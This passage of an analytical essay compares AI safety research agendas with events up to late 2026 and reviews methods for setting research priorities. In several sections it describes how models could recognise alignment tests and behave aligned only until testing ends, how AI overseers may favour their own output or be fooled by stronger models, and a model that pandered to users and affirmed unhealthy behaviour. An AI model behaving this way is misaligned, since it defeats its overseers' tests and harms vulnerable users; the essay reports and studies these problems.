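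A match doesn't show that a document forecast the problem, since most of these problems were visible in some form by 2024. None of the three documents predicted how fast they would grow. A match labeled "specific" may also involve different kinds of harm. Bowman covers misuse that could cause a catastrophe, but much of the recent growth in misuse has been in abusive sexual images, which he doesn't mention.

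The row on AI overseeing AI is odd because most of the authors saw it as a solution. Bowman made it central to his alignment plans, and Song and colleagues listed ways to improve it. By 2026, developers were using AI for their own safety tests and oversight, and Bengio and colleagues warned that staff may struggle to understand whether the arrangement works. Anwar and colleagues came closest to this concern, noting that language models tend to prefer their own output when grading answers, and that a poorly aligned overseer could miss problems or fall victim to a more powerful model.

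### Models that recognise tests

*Taken out of context* (2023) described this problem a year before any of the three lists appeared. The paper explains how a model that knows it is facing an alignment test could defeat the test. The model might write answers that persuade its particular graders, whether or not the answers are true, or it might behave exactly as an aligned model would while planning to change its behaviour once the test is over.

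According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task. Researchers later found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood their purpose.

Bowman wrote that once models can tell when and how someone is testing them, Anthropic will need a safety case for the tests themselves, with evidence that they reliably detect the dangers they are meant to detect. He expected the problem to get harder once models could plan without writing down their reasoning.

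Song and colleagues knew about the problem too. They cite the 2023 paper in a passage about building AI from separate parts that are easier to monitor, and in another passage, on the theory of agents, they note that some systems already behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. But their section on tests doesn't mention the problem. The 2026 edition gives it its own heading in that section, nearly three years after the paper. The delay was in deciding that a known problem deserved attention, so asking more people for ideas probably wouldn't have shortened it much.

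Bowman's requirement was precise and had an obvious owner, but the problem remained unsolved. Less than two years later, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, couldn't vouch for its own results on Claude 4.6, a model from Bowman's own company, Anthropic. His requirement was supposed to prevent this kind of failure. Anthropic may have had other good evidence about the model.

### Psychological harm to users

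All three documents did badly on mental health. Anwar and colleagues note in one clause that rules about how people use AI may do little to prevent self-harm. Song and colleagues mention mental health twice, as something that field tests could measure. They also explain that a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, but they don't connect this with mental health.

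In April 2025, the month of the first Singapore conference, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o had become excessively agreeable, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users. The 2026 edition lists mental health among its seven policy areas, and Bengio and colleagues report that language models have played a part in suicides.

Users noticed this problem before the experts did. The 2026 edition cites an analysis of a ChatGPT forum where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it. A conference of AI researchers and officials isn't a good way to detect this kind of problem, and reading the forum would have helped more than inviting a hundred more of them.

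The gap in *The Checklist* is easier to defend, because Bowman warns that he concentrates on technical research and catastrophic risks, and because a plan for superhuman AI could succeed even if chatbots harmed some people along the way. But a reader who took the list as a full account of what an AI company owes its users would be badly misled.

### Outside evaluators and a delayed training run

Bowman wanted independent organisations to judge safety cases and to be so widely trusted that people would be suspicious of any developer that avoided them. He thought Anthropic couldn't create these organisations itself. A commenter agreed that they were needed but thought Anthropic could do much more to help establish them.

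The commenter now looks at least partly right. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

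These arrangements let outsiders investigate and publish their findings. An evaluator who can publish a damning report has some influence over a release, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. Bowman had gone further and suggested that a company could commit to deferring to such organisations on decisions like releasing a new model.

The training delay is also a partial match. Bowman wanted Anthropic to prepare for an open-ended pause that would last until it had adequate safeguards. He thought such a pause could threaten the company's survival, and that preparation might make the damage recoverable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale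 research continued.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5–7% of its length, which gives safety research very little time to catch up. The delay is more useful as a rehearsal, since it shows that Anthropic can hold back a large training run when nothing forces it to. It is still unknown whether the company could survive an open-ended pause.

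Bowman's list and Anthropic's later decisions could both have come from the same discussions inside the company, so we can't credit *The Checklist* with either decision.

### What the second Singapore edition changed

The most visible change in 2026 is that societal resilience, which had one paragraph in 2025, became a fourth main area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown prevention alone wasn't enough.

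Some of the new chapter expands or reuses older material. The section on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem moved from the 2025 chapter on control. The old paragraph on resilience grew into a section on responding to incidents, and a short passage on checking the identity of AI agents grew into a section on the infrastructure and institutions that agents need.

Other additions respond more directly to events. Open-weight models have their own section, and a new passage covers how to measure how far companies have automated AI research and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. The companion report on agents goes beyond research, because a company can adopt its principles without waiting for another paper. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind the ten principles varies a lot.

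The second edition also has a conclusion, in which Bengio and colleagues concede that the contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise the research. They don't explain where the contributors differ.

Less visibly, some topics disappeared or shrank. Song and colleagues had passages on off-switches, corrigibility and the theory of agents. The 2026 main report has none, although one of the companion report's principles is that people should be able to interrupt an agent. Guaranteed safety shrank from a section to part of a paragraph, with a note that current methods aren't practical for frontier systems.

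So the writers were more willing to remove old topics than you would expect in an update of an existing text. They don't explain the cuts, but slow progress may be the reason. However, corrigibility matters most for systems more powerful than today's, and revising a document in response to recent incidents can easily push out work on problems that haven't caused any. A team working backwards from a safe superintelligence would be less likely to drop corrigibility.

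The document may also be updated too slowly. The two conferences were nearly 13 months apart, and the second text came out about two months after its meeting. If developments occur evenly through the year, they take between eight and nine months on average to enter the document, and about 15 months at most. Bengio and colleagues write that better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. If so, the next edition could come too late to set priorities for that work.

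A single author can update a list in an afternoon but doesn't have to, while an annual conference at least makes someone reread the old text.

### Whether listed items found owners

A list has given a problem an owner if someone takes on the work because of the list. A citation in a funding call or company policy doesn't prove this, because whoever wrote the call or policy may have chosen the topic first and looked for support afterwards.

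Listed topics can get more funding than unlisted ones even if the list had no effect. Suppose there are 100 possible topics, and funders were always going to support 30 of them. If well-informed experts write a list of 60 topics that includes those 30, half of the listed topics will get funding and none of the others will.

This is a realistic problem for the Singapore Consensus. Song and colleagues started from existing agendas, including those of AI companies, so people were already working on some items before they were listed. For example, the 2025 edition recommends research on monitoring users for misuse, and in September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its models. An AI company has obvious reasons to monitor for such misuse even if no list recommends it.

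Similarly, Bowman's goal of using interpretability to give strong assurances of safety still hasn't been reached, although Anthropic has had a team working on it throughout. Bowman described this work as one of the company's main research bets. Some developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how much it adds to simpler methods.

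The clearest signs of uptake are in other lists. The 2026 Singapore text cites the survey by Anwar and colleagues when discussing the difficulty of filtering training data, and O'Brien and colleagues used the survey to write their questionnaire. Singapore organised the 2026 meeting partly to drive investment in safety research, but Bengio and colleagues don't credit the first edition with any grant, institute programme or company commitment, though they would have had good reason to mention one. However, 15 months is a short time for a research programme to start, and funders rarely explain what persuaded them.

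Psychological harm and open-weight models are the two developments that none of the three lists assigns to anyone in particular. Responsibility for open-weight models is hard to assign even in principle, because a company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights the way it can withdraw its own chatbot. The developer can test the model before release, and governments can prepare for misuse, but nobody can take responsibility for every copy.

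Owners can also change their requirements. According to the 2026 edition, some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds or when new regulations took effect. Some revisions may be improvements, but a condition is closer to a priority than a requirement if the company that set it can rewrite it on reaching it. A commenter on *The Checklist* similarly argued in 2024 that Anthropic could amend its scaling policy with almost no consequences.

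### Safeguards that nobody applied

Some failures had little to do with missing research. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In their chapter on development, they more cautiously describe "some" incidents as "likely" preventable with established methods such as fine-tuning, adversarial testing and monitoring. They don't give a count, so the share is unknown.

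The distinction affects what a funder should pay for. If a safeguard stops 80% of incidents of some kind in the AI systems that have it, but only half of the relevant systems have it, it stops 40% of all such incidents.

| Change | Share of incidents stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Research makes the safeguard 90% effective | 45% |
| 90% of systems have the existing safeguard | 72% |

Abusive images of children seem to be a case like this. Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. Making safeguards harder to remove still needs research. The problem of models recognising tests is the opposite case, because companies have no established method they could adopt to solve it.

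The 2026 edition's conclusion goes further than the first edition's statement that technical work is necessary but not sufficient. Bengio and colleagues allow that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck, and write that market incentives failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had known how to mitigate for years. Since policy research is outside their scope, they mostly respond by proposing research into why companies fail to apply the safeguards they have. That research would be useful, but companies that already know how to prevent an incident also need a reason to spend the money.

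## Drafting methods that record both breadth and disagreement

The 2026 Singapore Consensus doesn't show where its contributors disagree about priorities. A better drafting method could, though no drafting method can make a company pay for safeguards. Forecasters and medical researchers have methods for collecting and comparing many people's opinions. Each method loses different information, so drafters could consider which parts to combine.

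### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from groups of experts. A typical study goes like this:

1. The organisers write a questionnaire and recruit a panel.
2. Each expert answers alone and anonymously, with reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons.
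4. The experts answer again, and can change their minds.
5. The organisers repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, or until the answers settle.

Anonymity makes panelists less likely to defer to the most senior member. The feedback clears up disagreements that come from misreading a question, so any that remain after several rounds are more likely to be real.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and 79% of the panel completed all three. On questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, consensus required more than 60% of the experts to choose the median rating and at least 90% to be within one point of it. The experts met this standard in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The gap is partly arithmetic, because a median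 at the top of the scale already requires about half of the experts to choose the top rating. Still, a median in the middle of the scale often reflects disagreement rather than agreement on a middle rating.

Even this strict standard can hide a dissenting minority. If 62 of 100 experts rate an item 5, 29 rate it 4 and 9 rate it 1, the item passes. Readers told only that the item reached consensus wouldn't know about those 9 experts, but a published chart of the ratings would show them.

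Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi's accuracy in 1999. Delphi panels were more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. These studies needed questions whose answers the researchers could check, and nobody can yet check an answer about what AI safety needs most.

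Delphi's main weakness for making lists is that the experts usually answer questions chosen by the organisers. The 24 risks in the AI survey included harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no category for such harm. The experts struggled to apply the scale and interpreted the questions in different ways. The organisers left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant.

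### Priority-setting partnerships in medicine

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, runs partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians supply research questions and agree on ten priorities for an illness or an area of care. Researchers' own choices can be a poor guide to what these people need. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* cites a 2000 study of knee osteoarthritis. The vast majority of published treatment studies were drug trials, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for these and wanted better research on physiotherapy and surgery.

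In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A steering group of about 12 patients, carers and clinicians agrees on the scope.
2. An open survey asks people which questions research should answer.
3. An information specialist sorts the answers, merges similar ones and rewrites them as clear questions.
4. The partnership checks existing research and removes questions that already have an answer.
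5. In a second survey, people choose the ten questions that matter most to them. The organisers count the choices of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians.
6. Between 12 and 30 people meet to rank the 25 or so most popular questions. They rank them in small mixed groups, look at the combined result, rank them again in new groups, and then settle the top ten together. If they can't agree, they may vote.

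*Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-month partnership.

| Stage | People taking part | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Open survey | 338 | 655 |
| Merging, and removing questions outside the scope | | 70 |
| Evidence check and more merging | | 46 |
| Second survey | 542 | 18 |
| Workshop | 27 | 10 |

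Counting the groups separately can change the result. In the second survey, 398 respondents were health professionals and 144 were patients, parents or others with experience of the care. Suppose 70% of the second group and 20% of the professionals choose question X, while 20% of the second group and 45% of the professionals choose question Y. If the organisers pool all the votes, Y wins by 38% to 33%. If they give the two groups equal weight, X wins by 45% to 32.5%. (The partnership averaged rankings instead of percentages, but for the same reason.)

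Equal weighting can still hide a disagreement, since a question that one group ranks first and another ranks last may end up in the middle and miss the shortlist. The James Lind Alliance reports that this has happened. A partnership on type 2 diabetes found that patients and clinicians differed so markedly that it refused to combine their rankings, and sent each group's top ten to the workshop instead. This is a good solution, but the workshop still produces a single list.

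The emergency-medicine partnership had a similar problem. A question about care for people with darker skin ranked fifth among respondents who weren't white, but the first analysis missed it because most respondents were white. Sloane and colleagues brought the question to the workshop's attention. It isn't in the final ten, so someone who reads only that list won't learn that one group ranked it so highly.

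The final list also depends on who attends. The James Lind Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could choose a different ten. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020) likewise concluded from interviews that uncertainties about the process may influence the result, and recommended reporting them. Merging also loses detail by turning precise questions into broad topics. One of the final ten in emergency medicine is how to improve the treatment and care of serious injuries, which could describe hundreds of studies.

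It is unclear how often the lists lead to research. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten topics had received funding. They interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, and found that priorities seemed more likely to become funded studies if the partner organisations stayed committed after publishing them. The emergency-medicine network, for example, organised its own research around its 2015 list, and studies have since addressed most of the priorities. That list came from a Delphi survey of clinicians alone, so it lacked patients' views.

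The partnership on Lyme disease is a warning for any field with deep disagreements. Doctors dispute the origin and treatment of the chronic form, and the patient organisation in charge couldn't recruit any clinical researchers for the steering group. Seven years later, no research in the UK had addressed the partnership's priorities.

### Recording dissent

A simpler approach is to let contributors attach their objections to a text. The UK government's rules for the International AI Safety Report allow this, and Ireland's representative did it for the interim edition. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Irish concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". This objection doesn't identify a finding that the writers could correct. A dissent is more useful if the dissenter names the disputed item,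 gives a reason and states what evidence would change their mind.

The UN's new scientific panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. According to the disclaimer in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning not unanimous. An earlier UN advisory body used almost the same disclaimer in *Governing AI for Humanity*, but called its agreement a "majority consensus".

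This rule lets a panel publish without giving every member a veto. But it covers the whole document, so a finding that all 40 members support would come with the same disclaimer as one that 25 support. Readers can't tell the two apart without a record of the support for each finding.

The panel sometimes gives the reasons experts disagree, which is more useful to readers than a count of how many hold each view. For example, it explains that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. A finance minister with a view on adoption can use that explanation to choose between the forecasts.

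### The Carnegie proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, after a workshop in July 2024. They doubted that one process could be fast, scientifically independent and acceptable to governments worldwide, so they proposed two.

| | UN report | Expert report |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the content | Scientists and member states together | Independent scientists |
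| Scope | A wide range of AI's risks and benefits | Risks of the most advanced AI |
| Frequency | Every few years | At least once a year |
| Main weakness | Slow, and open to political pressure | Less political support |

In their view, governments need more than scientific rigour to treat a report as legitimate. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft, but their involvement can also dilute the content, especially when the evidence is uncertain and the writers have to say how likely something is. Drafting with governments is also slow. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change typically takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Many governments care at least as much about AI's benefits as its risks, so a report may need to cover both to win their support, which leaves less room for each danger.

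By late 2026 there were two international assessments, but they didn't divide the work this way. The UN panel's members had full discretion over their report, which didn't need government approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement. The first part of that warning hasn't clearly come true. The UN report covers subjects as varied as farming and minority languages, but its summary also warns of catastrophic outcomes and of AI systems that people can't reliably control. The two assessments aren't fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

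### A combined procedure

The Carnegie proposal uses separate documents for wide participation and independent judgement. A single list could instead include both, at different stages of drafting. The procedure sketched below borrows from all of these methods, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. A large group proposes items. Each contributor sends in suggestions before seeing a draft, and nobody can veto anyone else's. Editors merge duplicates but keep the original wording available.
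2. The editors remove work that somebody has already finished, and publish the evidence for each removal.
3. The contributors vote. Each anonymously chooses ten items, reads a summary of the others' reasons and chooses again. The editors count academics, company staff, officials and campaigners separately.
4. Several small teams with different assumptions mark each item as necessary, helpful, absent or opposed in their own plan. For every item a team calls necessary, it explains in a sentence how the plan would fail without it. A team can also add an item that nobody proposed.
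5. The editors look for owners, and name one only if that person or organisation has agreed.
6. The published list shows the votes, each team's entry, the number of plans that need the item, any dissent and the owner.

The James Lind Alliance found that rating scales produce very small differences between questions, so choosing ten items works better than rating them all. The teams can mark any number of items as necessary, since a plan may need 15, but having to explain how the plan would fail without each one should discourage them from marking everything.

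### Three sample items

Suppose one team supports *The Checklist*, another supports *AI 2040: Plan A* and the third supports MIRI's halt. Their entries below follow from the earlier comparison of those plans, but the votes and owners are invented.

| Item | In contributors' top tens | *The Checklist* | Plan A | MIRI's halt | Plans that need it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence about how dangerous a system is | 70% | Necessary | Necessary | Helpful | 2 of 3 | Developers, for their own models |
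| AI systems do much of the alignment research | 35% | Necessary | Necessary | Opposed | 2 of 3 | Two AI companies |
| Inspectors can locate and monitor most AI chips | 20% | Absent | Necessary | Necessary | 2 of 3 | None |

An ordinary priority list would include all three items, perhaps in this order if its writers ranked them by votes. A funder with money for only two would then leave out chip monitoring. A funder who relied on *The Checklist* would also leave it out, because the paper doesn't mention it. The combined list shows that two plans fail without chip monitoring, no plan opposes it, and nobody has taken it on. That makes it a strong candidate for new money if the funder thinks at least one of those two plans is realistic.

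Producing better evidence has the widest support, but the developers already fund this work. The funder should find out how much they are spending before adding money, and might do more good by paying outsiders to check the developers' results.

Automated alignment research is necessary in as many plans as chip monitoring, but the dissent shows that the two are not equally safe to support. MIRI's team might object that AI systems good enough to do this research are among the systems a halt should prevent. A funder can reasonably reject that objection, but should know that the grant favours one strategy over another. *The Checklist* by itself records the need but not the objection, and a typical compendium records neither.

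Because the list keeps the teams' entries separate, funders can also weight them by their confidence in each plan. As a crude measure, they could score an item 1 if it is necessary, 0.5 if helpful, 0 if absent and −1 if opposed.

| Item | Equal belief in all three plans | 80% *The Checklist*, 10% each for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence about danger | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| AI does much of the alignment research | 0.33 | 0.80 |
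| Chip monitoring | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The first funder would put chip monitoring second, and the other would put it last. Both use the same list and can see which belief causes the difference. The score doesn't measure how much a grant would achieve, so they would have to judge that separately.

### What it would cost

The full procedure would probably take about a year. James Lind Alliance partnerships typically need 12 to 18 months to agree on their priorities, and a faster one in emergency medicine still kept each survey open for eight weeks and spent three months between surveys sorting questions and checking evidence. The staffing needs are moderate. The James Lind Alliance estimates 20 to 30 days of work for an information specialist, plus a coordinator for at least one or two days a week. AI research moves quickly, so the evidence check might need more work. The organisers could save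 time by asking the small teams to update their entries every few months and repeating the whole survey less often.

Publishing dissent also has political drawbacks. Officials who want to persuade a sceptical minister may prefer a short statement that a hundred experts support to a table full of objections, and a company that opposes regulation could quote the objections as proof that nobody knows what to do. Some contributors would also stay away. An AI company, for example, might not want to state publicly that its plan conflicts with a limit its own government is considering. Anonymous voting protects individuals, but the teams' entries are useful only if readers know whose plan they describe. If one side boycotts the process, as the clinical researchers apparently did with Lyme disease, the list will show less disagreement than there is.

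Counting plans can also favour popular assumptions. Suppose the organisers recruit five teams instead of three, and the two extra teams have plans much like *The Checklist*. Automated alignment research is now necessary in four plans out of five, and chip monitoring in only two, although only the selection of teams has changed. Publishing each team's assumptions would help, as would counting nearly identical plans as one. The organisers could also reserve places for teams with unpopular assumptions, but they would have to choose which of those teams to invite, and could easily leave out the one that turns out to be right.
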